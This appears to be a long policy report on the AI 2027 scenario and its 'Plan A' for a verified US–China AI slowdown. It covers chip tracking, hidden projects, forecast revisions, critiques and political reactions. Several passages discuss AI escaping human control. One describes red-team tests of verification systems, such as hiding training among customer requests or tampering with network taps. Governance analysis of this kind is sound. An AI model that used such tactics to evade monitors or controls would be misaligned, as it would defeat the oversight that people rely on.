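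A breakthrough in algorithms could defeat the plan. If someone found a way to build superhuman AI with a few ordinary servers, neither government could find everywhere it might be running. One commenter on the announcement therefore wanted to make sharing advanced AI research a crime. An author replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to it if governments were willing to impose it. Another participant pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of the breakthrough, both governments could still use it in secret.

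### How dangerous is a hidden project?

The authors estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute) at the start of 2029, so China could hide the equivalent of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The authors' median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project.

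AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute, though the factor could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8. By the same rule, a hidden project with a hundredth of the compute would take about 36 times as long.

How long a hidden project would take depends heavily on its size. Suppose a leading company with 20 million H100s, a tenth of the world's total, would need one year to go through an intelligence explosion. By this rule, a hidden project with 500,000 would need almost 18 years, but one with 1.5 million would need only about seven and a half. The authors' own model, which is more detailed and allows for leaked algorithms, gives more than ten years, according to Alexander. Even so, the plan's margin of safety could disappear if inspectors missed a few times as many chips as expected.

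A hidden project would also have practical problems. It would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out. It would need electricity and staff, and any staff member might reveal it. These difficulties get worse with time, but so does the danger from improved algorithms, which is another reason the authors don't want the pause to last indefinitely.

### What happens if the deal collapses?

Plan A lets compute grow, which creates what Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, calls "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down in the late 2030s, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and could quickly switch them to AI research. Kokotajlo acknowledges that they might have ten or even a hundred times as many. If the authors' rule also works in the other direction, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two months with ten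 times the compute, and ten days with a hundred times.

The authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. The data centres could have kill switches that the rival controls, or each country could build in a place its rival could easily attack without starting a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada.

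Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a similar deterrent, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Their version doesn't need an agreement, but under Plan A the two governments would arrange the means of destruction in advance, which should make an attack less likely to cause a war by accident.

The threat could become harder to carry out as the plan succeeds. By 2036, AI systems do most of the work in the American economy, and nearly all of them run on chips made after the deal began. A government that triggered the kill switches would destroy the other country's economy and expect the same in return. That might deter both sides from cheating, but it might also make a president reluctant to respond to a small violation and give enormous power to a hacker who got control of the switches.

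Governments could reduce the problem by allowing fewer new chips. The AI Futures Project says it would like to see a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute, and admits that this would be easier to enforce. One person who worked on the plan for months guessed that tight limits on chip supply alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. But the world would have to give up some of the growth expected under Plan A, and a hidden project of a given size would be larger relative to the legal ones.

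### Would the two governments ever agree?

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Lawfare noted that Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

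In the scenario, China agrees partly because it expects to lose the race and would do better under a deal that keeps the two countries level. Chinese leaders also have their own reasons to fear social upheaval and loss of control. The deal may put off the United States, which would lose much of its lead under Plan A. A reader of Forethought's critique asked whether anyone was working on a deal that would instead preserve the present balance of power. To accept Plan A, American leaders would have to believe that uncontrolled AI was a greater danger to them than a stronger China.

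A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks few politicians will seek such an agreement, because most of them treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader expects politicians who do take superintelligence seriously to nationalise the AI companies before they negotiate with China, and doubts that a government could make such a deal while leaving the technology in private hands. Inspectors could still verify a deal after nationalisation, since they can count chips whoever owns them. But spreading power across several companies would be harder if one government owned them all.

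The plan's presentation may also limit its appeal. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicted that most people would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences about points such as slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring compute and threatening to destroy it. His list omits total research transparency, which the authors consider one of the plan's two most important policies.

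Other critics fear that tracking chips would lead to a surveillance state, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project's plan would keep most everyday chatbot conversations private, but companies would have to log work in risky fields such as chip manufacturing and research on dangerous diseases. It would also ban releasing the weights of some models. A defender of the plan wrote that it would still work reasonably well without the ban and with more private use. That would be a sensible concession, since the plan's checks for secret training depend much less on reading people's conversations.

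Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so slower American research would slow them down too. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. An American president could start this without waiting for China to agree. This approach would be riskier than a joint deal if Chinese companies need American research less than he believes, so officials would want to measure Chinese progress carefully from the beginning.

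### Lost benefits and the case for a full halt

Alexander expects people who want AI to advance as fast as possible to complain that Plan A would postpone its benefits. He replies that expert-level AI could cure cancer by 2035 and end poverty within a decade, so progress under Plan A would still be faster than most enthusiasts expect. This is persuasive if the authors are right about how much expert-level AI can do. If they overestimate it, people could die of diseases that a faster programme would have cured, though that programme would also bring the risks the authors want to avoid.

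Other critics think Plan A is too permissive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a stricter agreement. As in Plan A, the United States and China would lead it and inspectors would track chips. But it would cap the computation used to train any model and ban research that advances toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI systems. Training could exceed the cap only when doing so no longer carried catastrophic risks, and the proposal sets no target year for that.

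Plan A includes a similar strategy, called Plan S, as one of its alternatives. The authors worry that a long halt would break down before it achieved much, and that the race would then resume under worse conditions. To address this, the commenter who doubted the regulators proposed that the two governments destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years.

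One author thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried mainly about a hidden project. A country with 100,000 secret chips would have little advantage in a world full of AI, but the same chips could be decisive in a world that had given up advanced chips, particularly if a secret team improved its algorithms for ten years while everyone else made no progress. The commenter replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would probably not try to cheat, and would bomb anyone else who did.

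Under a halt, people might use the time to make progress on alignment through theory and small experiments, and wait for politics to improve. Under Plan A, they could study powerful systems and get help from them, but would have to keep those systems under control for years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's survey doubts that this would work. If millions of AI systems matched the best human experts, the commenter expects superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the plan.

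A full halt is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks expert-level AI can't be controlled, or that regulators can't limit algorithmic progress. Plan A is better if alignment requires experiments on powerful models and the deal is unlikely to last more than ten or fifteen years. Supporters of both options want the same chip registry and inspections, which could begin before they resolve their disagreement.

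### What engineers still have to build

Alexander wrote that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. If a president might want it in 2028, most of the work would have to happen in 2027. Several important parts of it don't exist yet in a form that two hostile governments could rely on.

The inference-only retrofit is the most urgent. Engineers have begun work on parts of it, but the AI Futures Project says much more remains to be done. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft that invites experts to find its faults, describes a system that could be added to existing data centres. Building the checks into the chips would take longer, because Nvidia could not add them to a new generation before 2028.

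Inspectors also need a way to check a company's calculations without learning its secrets or its customers' data. Mathematical proofs that verify the calculations and reveal nothing else would be ideal, but at present they would increase the computation needed to run a model by several orders of magnitude. The alternative is to check the confidential data at a secure facility. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers, calls transferring the data there a key challenge, since new equipment could give spies another way in. It also describes verification research as a tiny field that is short of people and money.

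Nobody has shown that a data centre can keep model weights safe from a determined government. In the scenario, both countries quickly become confident that their data centres can, and they start training again in January 2030. The authors say that the date could slip, but that the countries eventually have to agree on whether the weights are safe.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests how to test whether such systems work. A well-funded team of attackers would have the final say over the tests and would publish the results, including the failures. The attackers could hide a training run among ordinary customer requests, tamper with a network tap, or try to get dummy weights past the one-megabyte cap. Chinese and American engineers would both have to take part, since each government would otherwise suspect the other's equipment. The chip registry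 needs a separate test, in which a cooperative company could secretly move several thousand chips to see how many officials find.

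## Do the recommendations hold if the forecast is wrong?

Plan A doesn't begin until 2029, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If so, much of Plan A would come too late. But if that AI arrives twenty years later than forecast, the world could give up a great deal to prevent something that was not about to happen. The team has revised its dates several times, so a recommendation is weak if it makes sense for only one date.

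### How the dates moved

Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started on it in 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten, because it would have been annoying to change. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. Kokotajlo later recalled, in an exchange with readers of the AI Futures Project blog, that Lifland's median had been 2030 or 2032.

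The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, four newspapers reporting on the team's newer model compared the old most likely year with a new median-based prediction, which made the change look larger than it was.

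The team has also changed what it forecasts. Its original model predicted when AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone. The next model predicted a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November update is mainly about a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

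| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2030 or 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The dates alone understate how far the forecasts moved, because the milestones differ. Kokotajlo went from expecting AGI in 2028 to expecting only automated coding in late 2029. Lifland then moved just as sharply in the other direction. In August 2026 he expected automated coding in 2030, and less than three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027.

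The later dates came partly from the team's more cautious model of December 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) explained why the dates then moved earlier. New models were completing longer coding tasks, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

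In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x and the speed-up at the Automated Coder milestone at 20x. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so this quantity must double about 4.25 times to rise from 1 to 19. The milestone would then arrive in May 2028 if each doubling takes five months, or in November 2027 at the 3.5 months suggested by adjusted surveys of Anthropic's staff.

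The team had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that its forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a predicted milestone came late because governments imposed a pause, the delay would not count against the forecasts.

The November change came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Several simple extrapolations by the team put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027. The authors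 all gave chances between 35% and 65% that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

### What critics found wrong with the model

A physicist writing as titotal published a long criticism of the original timelines model in June 2025. One version of the model extended METR's "time horizon" trend, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The AI Futures Project admitted in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that there was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on research speed. Fixing it made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine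 months later.

Other corrections, some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger effect. Under Lifland's assumptions, they together moved this version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500 but rejected most of titotal's other objections.

titotal and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the shape of the trend. The original model gave 45% weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. titotal thought this was too much, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it was too little, because an AI that was better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity.

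The curve's shape makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that takes 80 months. The team's argument shows that the curve has to bend upward at some point if AI is ever to surpass people at everything, but not whether the bend has started or how sharp it will be. As titotal pointed out, many different curves fit the data so far.

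The team also checks its work by comparing the scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. On AI's speed-up of research, progress was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A member of the team replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, the team thought the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this swing may be real, but the team's estimate of the research speed-up went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it in nine months, which suggests that nobody can yet measure it well.

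Naam (2026) was one of two critics who questioned the November forecast directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's pace of one doubling every four months. If real work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor, then, the forecast would be off by a couple of years. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon was growing much more slowly than forecast, which could mean a far longer delay.

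Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will quickly lead to superintelligence. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which automated AI researchers can't easily collect. METR's study offers no evidence on that point, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who already held this view.

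### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known account of a slower future in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that a better model does not change the economy until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades. Law, safety rules and ordinary caution slow adoption most where mistakes are most dangerous.

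Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making institutions better able to withstand and recover from whatever harm AI causes. They don't think society should organise its policy around superintelligence. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and leave everyone else dependent on those few.

Late in 2025 they wrote an essay with members of the AI 2027 team about what both groups believe. Both agreed that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment. Their shared policy positions were:

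- People should not let AI systems make important decisions or control critical systems on their own.
- AI companies should be transparent, accept audits and report problems.
- Governments should learn to track and understand what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for signs of one.

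The last position is perhaps the most useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intelligence explosion unlikely, but someone who agrees can still want the government to notice if one happens. The list does not include an agreement with China to slow AI down.

### Which recommendations depend on speed?

Some of a policy's benefits arrive only if AI progress is fast. The policy is worth adopting if *b* + *p* × *e* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit it brings even if progress is slow, *e* is the extra benefit if there is an intelligence explosion, *p* is the probability of an explosion, and *c* is the policy's cost.

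*b* may already exceed *c* for publishing model specs, because users want to know, however fast AI improves, whether a chatbot has instructions to favour its owner. Capability notices would be little burden in a slow world because companies would seldom have anything to announce. Safety cases would stay short while models were weak. Similarly, employees would use whistleblower protection only when they saw something worth reporting, which could be an ordinary danger such as a product that harms children. Government experts would have work in either world because officials already have to deal with AI-assisted hacking.

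The case for giving 10,000 outsiders access to unreleased models depends more on fast progress. Access brings a real risk of misuse, and its main benefit is that outsiders can study systems far more capable than the public ones. If progress is slow, a model six months from release is only a little better than the public one, and the outsiders could do much of the same research by waiting.

With a verified slowdown, *c* is large and *b* is small. If AI improves gradually, societies can respond to each problem as it appears, and a slowdown mostly delays medicines and economic growth. The case for it therefore depends on *p* × *e*. Suppose a ten-year slowdown would be as bad as a 2% risk of catastrophe, and would reduce the risk of catastrophe in an intelligence explosion from 40% to 15%. The slowdown is then worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 8%. Someone who thinks the slowdown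 would be five times as bad would have to put the chance above 40%. Neither threshold requires being sure that an explosion is coming, but someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject the plan.

The forecast could be too fast because AGI arrives late, or because it arrives soon but then takes decades to improve itself. A late arrival doesn't weaken the case for an eventual slowdown, since an intelligence explosion in 2045 could be just as dangerous as one in 2027. It is a reason to prepare now and sign an agreement later, particularly as Alexander expects arms agreements to weaken over time. But if AI systems never speed up AI research very much, the slowdown would have no intelligence explosion to prevent.

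Chip registries and inference-only equipment depend on the forecast more than disclosure does, but less than a slowdown does. They cost far less than stopping research, and governments can't set them up quickly in a crisis. A government that thinks an explosion is unlikely might still pay for them as insurance. They could also have drawbacks if AI progress is slow, for example if a future government used the registry to control who has access to computing power.

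The November forecast creates the opposite problem, because Plan A may now be too slow. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the method for training one, and maybe the weights. An immediate pause would not have to wait for new monitoring equipment, but it would require companies to trust one another and the United States to accept that Chinese companies might keep going.

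In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a good plan has to work if the crucial events happen that year and have a fallback if they don't. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well in 2027. By his standard, the AI 2027 authors need both their modest early measures and their more ambitious agreement, and a way to move quickly from one to the other.

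### Testing a policy by writing out what happens

The team calls its method for judging policies "scenario scrutiny". A writer assumes that a government adopts a proposed policy, then describes, step by step, what everyone does next. The story has to include details that a policy paper can leave out, such as who enforces the rule and what a rival does in response.

Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that needing a major actor to behave "significantly contrary to its incentives" counts against a plan. This doesn't rule the plan out, but its supporters should explain why the actor would behave that way. The reader had objected that real leaders act from ego or whim, and gave tariffs as an example.

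According to Marsh, data centres secure enough to keep out even a hostile government's spies would greatly reduce the risk of anyone stealing model weights. But outsiders also learn about secret progress through spies and leaks, so better security could make it easier to hide an intelligence explosion. It could also speed up the race, because a company has more reason to spend money building a model if it doesn't expect rivals to steal it quickly.

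Suppose that in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has locked rooms, logged computers and screened staff from the start. China fails to steal Agent-2 in February 2027, so DeepCent is probably further behind in October, and OpenBrain can pause for longer. But the same security makes it much harder for an employee to get the safety team's memo to a newspaper. Without the leak, there is no public backlash, the White House has no reason to set up the Oversight Committee, and nobody votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain is then less likely to pause.

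Someone could write a different version in which OpenBrain's leaders feel less threatened by China and listen to the safety team without outside pressure. The exercise can't show which version is more likely, but it does suggest improving the policy by combining strong protection for weights with a secure way for employees to report dangers to officials. Plan A goes further by keeping the weights secure and making the research public.

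Scenario scrutiny is better at finding ways a policy could fail than at showing that it will work, because a story follows a single path and its writer chooses how everyone responds. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that adding details makes a story more useful to think with but less likely to come true. Writers can also give their characters powers that nobody really has. A reader of the AI Futures Project post warned that scenarios contain unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without enforcement.

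The method also cannot settle disagreements about speed. A policy that works in *AI 2027* has been tested in a world where AI research takes off in a few months. Someone would have to write another scenario to test whether it also makes sense in the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and titotal wrote one called "Slopworld", though not as a forecast. Few policies have been tested in several scenarios written by people who disagree.

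### Export controls and sabotage

Policies that strengthen the United States against China could make a deal more or less likely, and Marsh thinks the effect depends on which country is more reluctant. If China is more reluctant, American strength might persuade it to negotiate. If both are nearly ready to agree, making the race safer for the United States could remove its reason to sign.

The case for export controls on AI chips, for example, can change with the forecast. If an intelligence explosion is close, the controls deny China computing power when it matters most. If it is ten years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls encourage it to do so. They also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are harder for inspectors to find later. Marsh prefers a version that lets companies export chips fitted with verification technology.

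He is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, because these would slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry. But over a long enough period, they too could backfire by pushing China to develop its own machines.

He has further worries about preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres. The preparations could give the United States a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations. But China might respond by hardening its data centres, which would make its progress more secret, or by attacking first. He thinks actual sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly start a world war. These objections hardly depend on when AGI arrives, unlike his doubts about chip controls.

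### The Institute for Progress's list

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, drew up 23 "low-regret" recommendations for IFP, the Institute for Progress. They were responding to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace AI development. IFP found evidence that companies are automating their research but was much less sure how far this would accelerate AI. It noted that full automation might do no more than keep current progress going. It therefore chose policies that meet five criteria:

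- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise.
- They don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion addresses disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, for example, would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The list overlaps considerably with what the *AI 2027* authors want, but not on the points where they are unsure.

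| Policy | The authors and Marsh | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing model specs and safety plans | For | For, with a legal duty |
| Publishing how much AI speeds up research | For | For, but voluntary |
| Whistleblower protection | For | For |
| More government experts | For | For, with more staff for CAISI |
| Tools for verifying an agreement | For | For, including a fully verifiable data centre |
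| Highly secure data centres | Unsure | For, starting with a prototype in a government facility |
| Stricter export controls | Divided | For, on both chips and chipmaking machines |
| A verified slowdown | For | Prepare thresholds and plans, but don't commit to one now |

IFP's approach to slowing down is conditional. CAISI would work with companies and outside experts to set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, officials would consider shifting some of its resources away from that research. IFP argues that this could help people who disagree about the future to compromise, because sceptics can accept a strict rule that they expect never to apply.

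The compromise works only if the thresholds are reached early enough for officials to act. In *AI 2027*, a threshold set at a progress multiplier of 10 might leave them three months. A lower threshold would give them more time but would also interrupt more harmless research, so the sceptic would be less willing to accept it.

IFP also recommends extending America's lead over China, to give the United States more time and leverage. This part of the low-regret list depends on an assumption about how China would react. A policy that has little downside if AI advances slowly can still do harm if it advances quickly, and Marsh fears that some of these policies would make a deal less likely. More evidence about the speed of AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether a stronger United States would lead China to negotiate or to race harder.

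## How did politicians and officials respond to the scenario?

Vice President JD Vance, the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*, worried about what China would do if the United States slowed down. He did not adopt the authors' advice. Other politicians have said that superintelligence could escape human control, but have not said whether they had read *AI 2027*. A few of them think the United States should therefore race harder. AI researchers and company leaders were giving similar warnings at the time, so politicians who agree with the scenario may have gotten the idea elsewhere.

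### Vance and the idea of a pause

Over a million people read AI 2027 in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, an early reader, interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later, the Times released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation Douthat had held with Vance in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Vance mentioned that he had read Kokotajlo's paper.

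Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved by Chinese-controlled AI.

Observers disagreed about what Vance's answer showed. One critic thought AI 2027 had completely failed to persuade the White House to take a pause seriously, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose an arms race. Another reader found this uncharitable, arguing that American policymakers had treated every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so a vice president who did not dismiss a pause at once was already a very good result.

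Both readings fit what Vance said, but the hopeful one overstates the scenario's influence. Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause, and Vance did not commit himself to anything by admitting he was uncertain.

Vance's fear of China also closely matches something Kokotajlo had told Douthat. Kokotajlo imagined that the United States and China both had superintelligence, but one kept it locked away while the other used it throughout its economy and military. Within about a year, he said, the second country would have complete technological dominance and might be able to shoot down the first one's nuclear missiles. He also expected a president to be "very sympathetic" to AI systems that asked for fewer regulations to stay ahead of China.

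Kokotajlo was explaining why governments might race, which he thought would end in disaster. In his answer, Vance considered the possible downsides of a pause but said much less about the dangers of continuing with an AI that nobody controls.

Vance's other statements put even more weight on competition. In a radio interview reported in The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he told the conservative host Glenn Beck that the United States was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" of China. He considered that a narrow lead and feared that America might never regain it if it lost the lead. That was roughly the lead that the authors' Plan B would use for alignment research, but Vance wanted to use it to keep innovating, and he rejected European-style regulation.

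By September 2026, AI companies were themselves asking for limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development in a long essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned that humanity could lose control of its future to AI. Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared the request to a Trojan horse, as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that Americans shouldn't be scared.

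Kokotajlo shares Vance's suspicion of the AI companies, but he concludes that outsiders should see what the companies are doing and that the government should restrain them. Vance concluded that the government should be careful about regulating at all.

Vance sounded more worried in early December. Speaking at Samford University in Alabama, he warned that progress in AI could in effect make Americans wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian news site Infox. The scenario also raises this concern about work and economic power, but Douthat had asked about a different danger.

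### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, who had made early policy recommendations with Kokotajlo in a 2024 Time op-ed, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out. He was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, and left in August.

The plan required none of the op-ed's four measures. It did call on CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for national security risks. It also supported hiring AI researchers into government and funding work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. These proposals are close to what Kokotajlo and Marsh want from the executive branch, but many people with no connection to AI 2027 also wanted them.

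An executive order that President Trump signed on the day the plan came out comes closest to the op-ed's proposals. The order aims to keep ideologically biased AI out of the federal government. Companies selling language models to agencies can show that they are open about any ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Kokotajlo and Ball had argued that publishing a spec helps people recognise bias. But they wanted the public to be able to read the spec, and Kokotajlo was at least as concerned about rules in it that might help someone seize power.

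The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. That could discourage some of the state laws through which the op-ed's measures were most likely to take effect. Ball, one of the op-ed's two authors, had real influence over the plan through his job, but it mostly reflected the administration's aim of winning the race.

Another White House adviser rejected the kind of future that AI 2027 describes. David Sacks, then the administration's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer" story of a rapid take-off had proved wrong. He said that in this story one model improves itself and leaves the others far behind, but that the leading models were actually staying close together.

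His evidence was weak against AI 2027 in particular. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals trail it by only three to nine months, and its research does not speed up dramatically until 2027. Models could therefore have been close in capability in August 2025 whether or not the scenario was right.

### What Congress discussed without the scenario

A month after Vance's interview, on 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about why American AI must lead. The first eleven members to question the three witnesses discussed several of the scenario's main ideas with them, including superintelligence, loss of control and a possible agreement with China. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), does not mention AI 2027 in those exchanges or in the witnesses' opening statements.

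The witnesses were Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist.

| Speaker | Danger the speaker described | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | A rogue AI breaking free of human control, and Chinese dominance | No release of AGI until people know it is safe |
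| Mark Beall | A superintelligence race that threatens every country | Classified tests of loss-of-control risk, and possibly talks with China |
| Jack Clark | Misuse, and AI acting in ways its makers don't intend | Export controls and federal testing through CAISI |
| Thomas Mahnken | China overtaking a country that slows down out of fear | Faster innovation and better protection of American data |
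| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | China reaching superintelligence first | A national effort with the urgency of the Manhattan Project |
| Seth Moulton (Democrat) | Adversaries using AI weapons without moral limits | Winning the race, and an agreement like the Geneva Conventions |

Torres agreed with much of the scenario but rejected its authors' advice. He thought, much as officials do in AI 2027, that the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He took this as a reason to race, whereas Kokotajlo takes it as a reason for an agreement because he doubts that the winner would control what it had built.

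Beall came closest to the authors' position. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Beall (2025) went further in his written testimony, saying that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries might need a treaty. He left both points out of his spoken remarks, in which he suggested that the government should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, and that guardrails might be possible if both sides could verify them.

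Clark told the committee he thought companies could build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027, a timetable much like the scenario's. He was giving the expectations of his own company, Anthropic, so members who left the hearing worried about 2027 could have got the date from him rather than from AI 2027.

Two other members raised the scenario's central concerns more directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the risks of automating AI research, and Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the level of awareness at the hearing would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Mowshowitz was also encouraged in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but noted that most of the talk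 was about beating China and that Tokuda had left no time for an answer.

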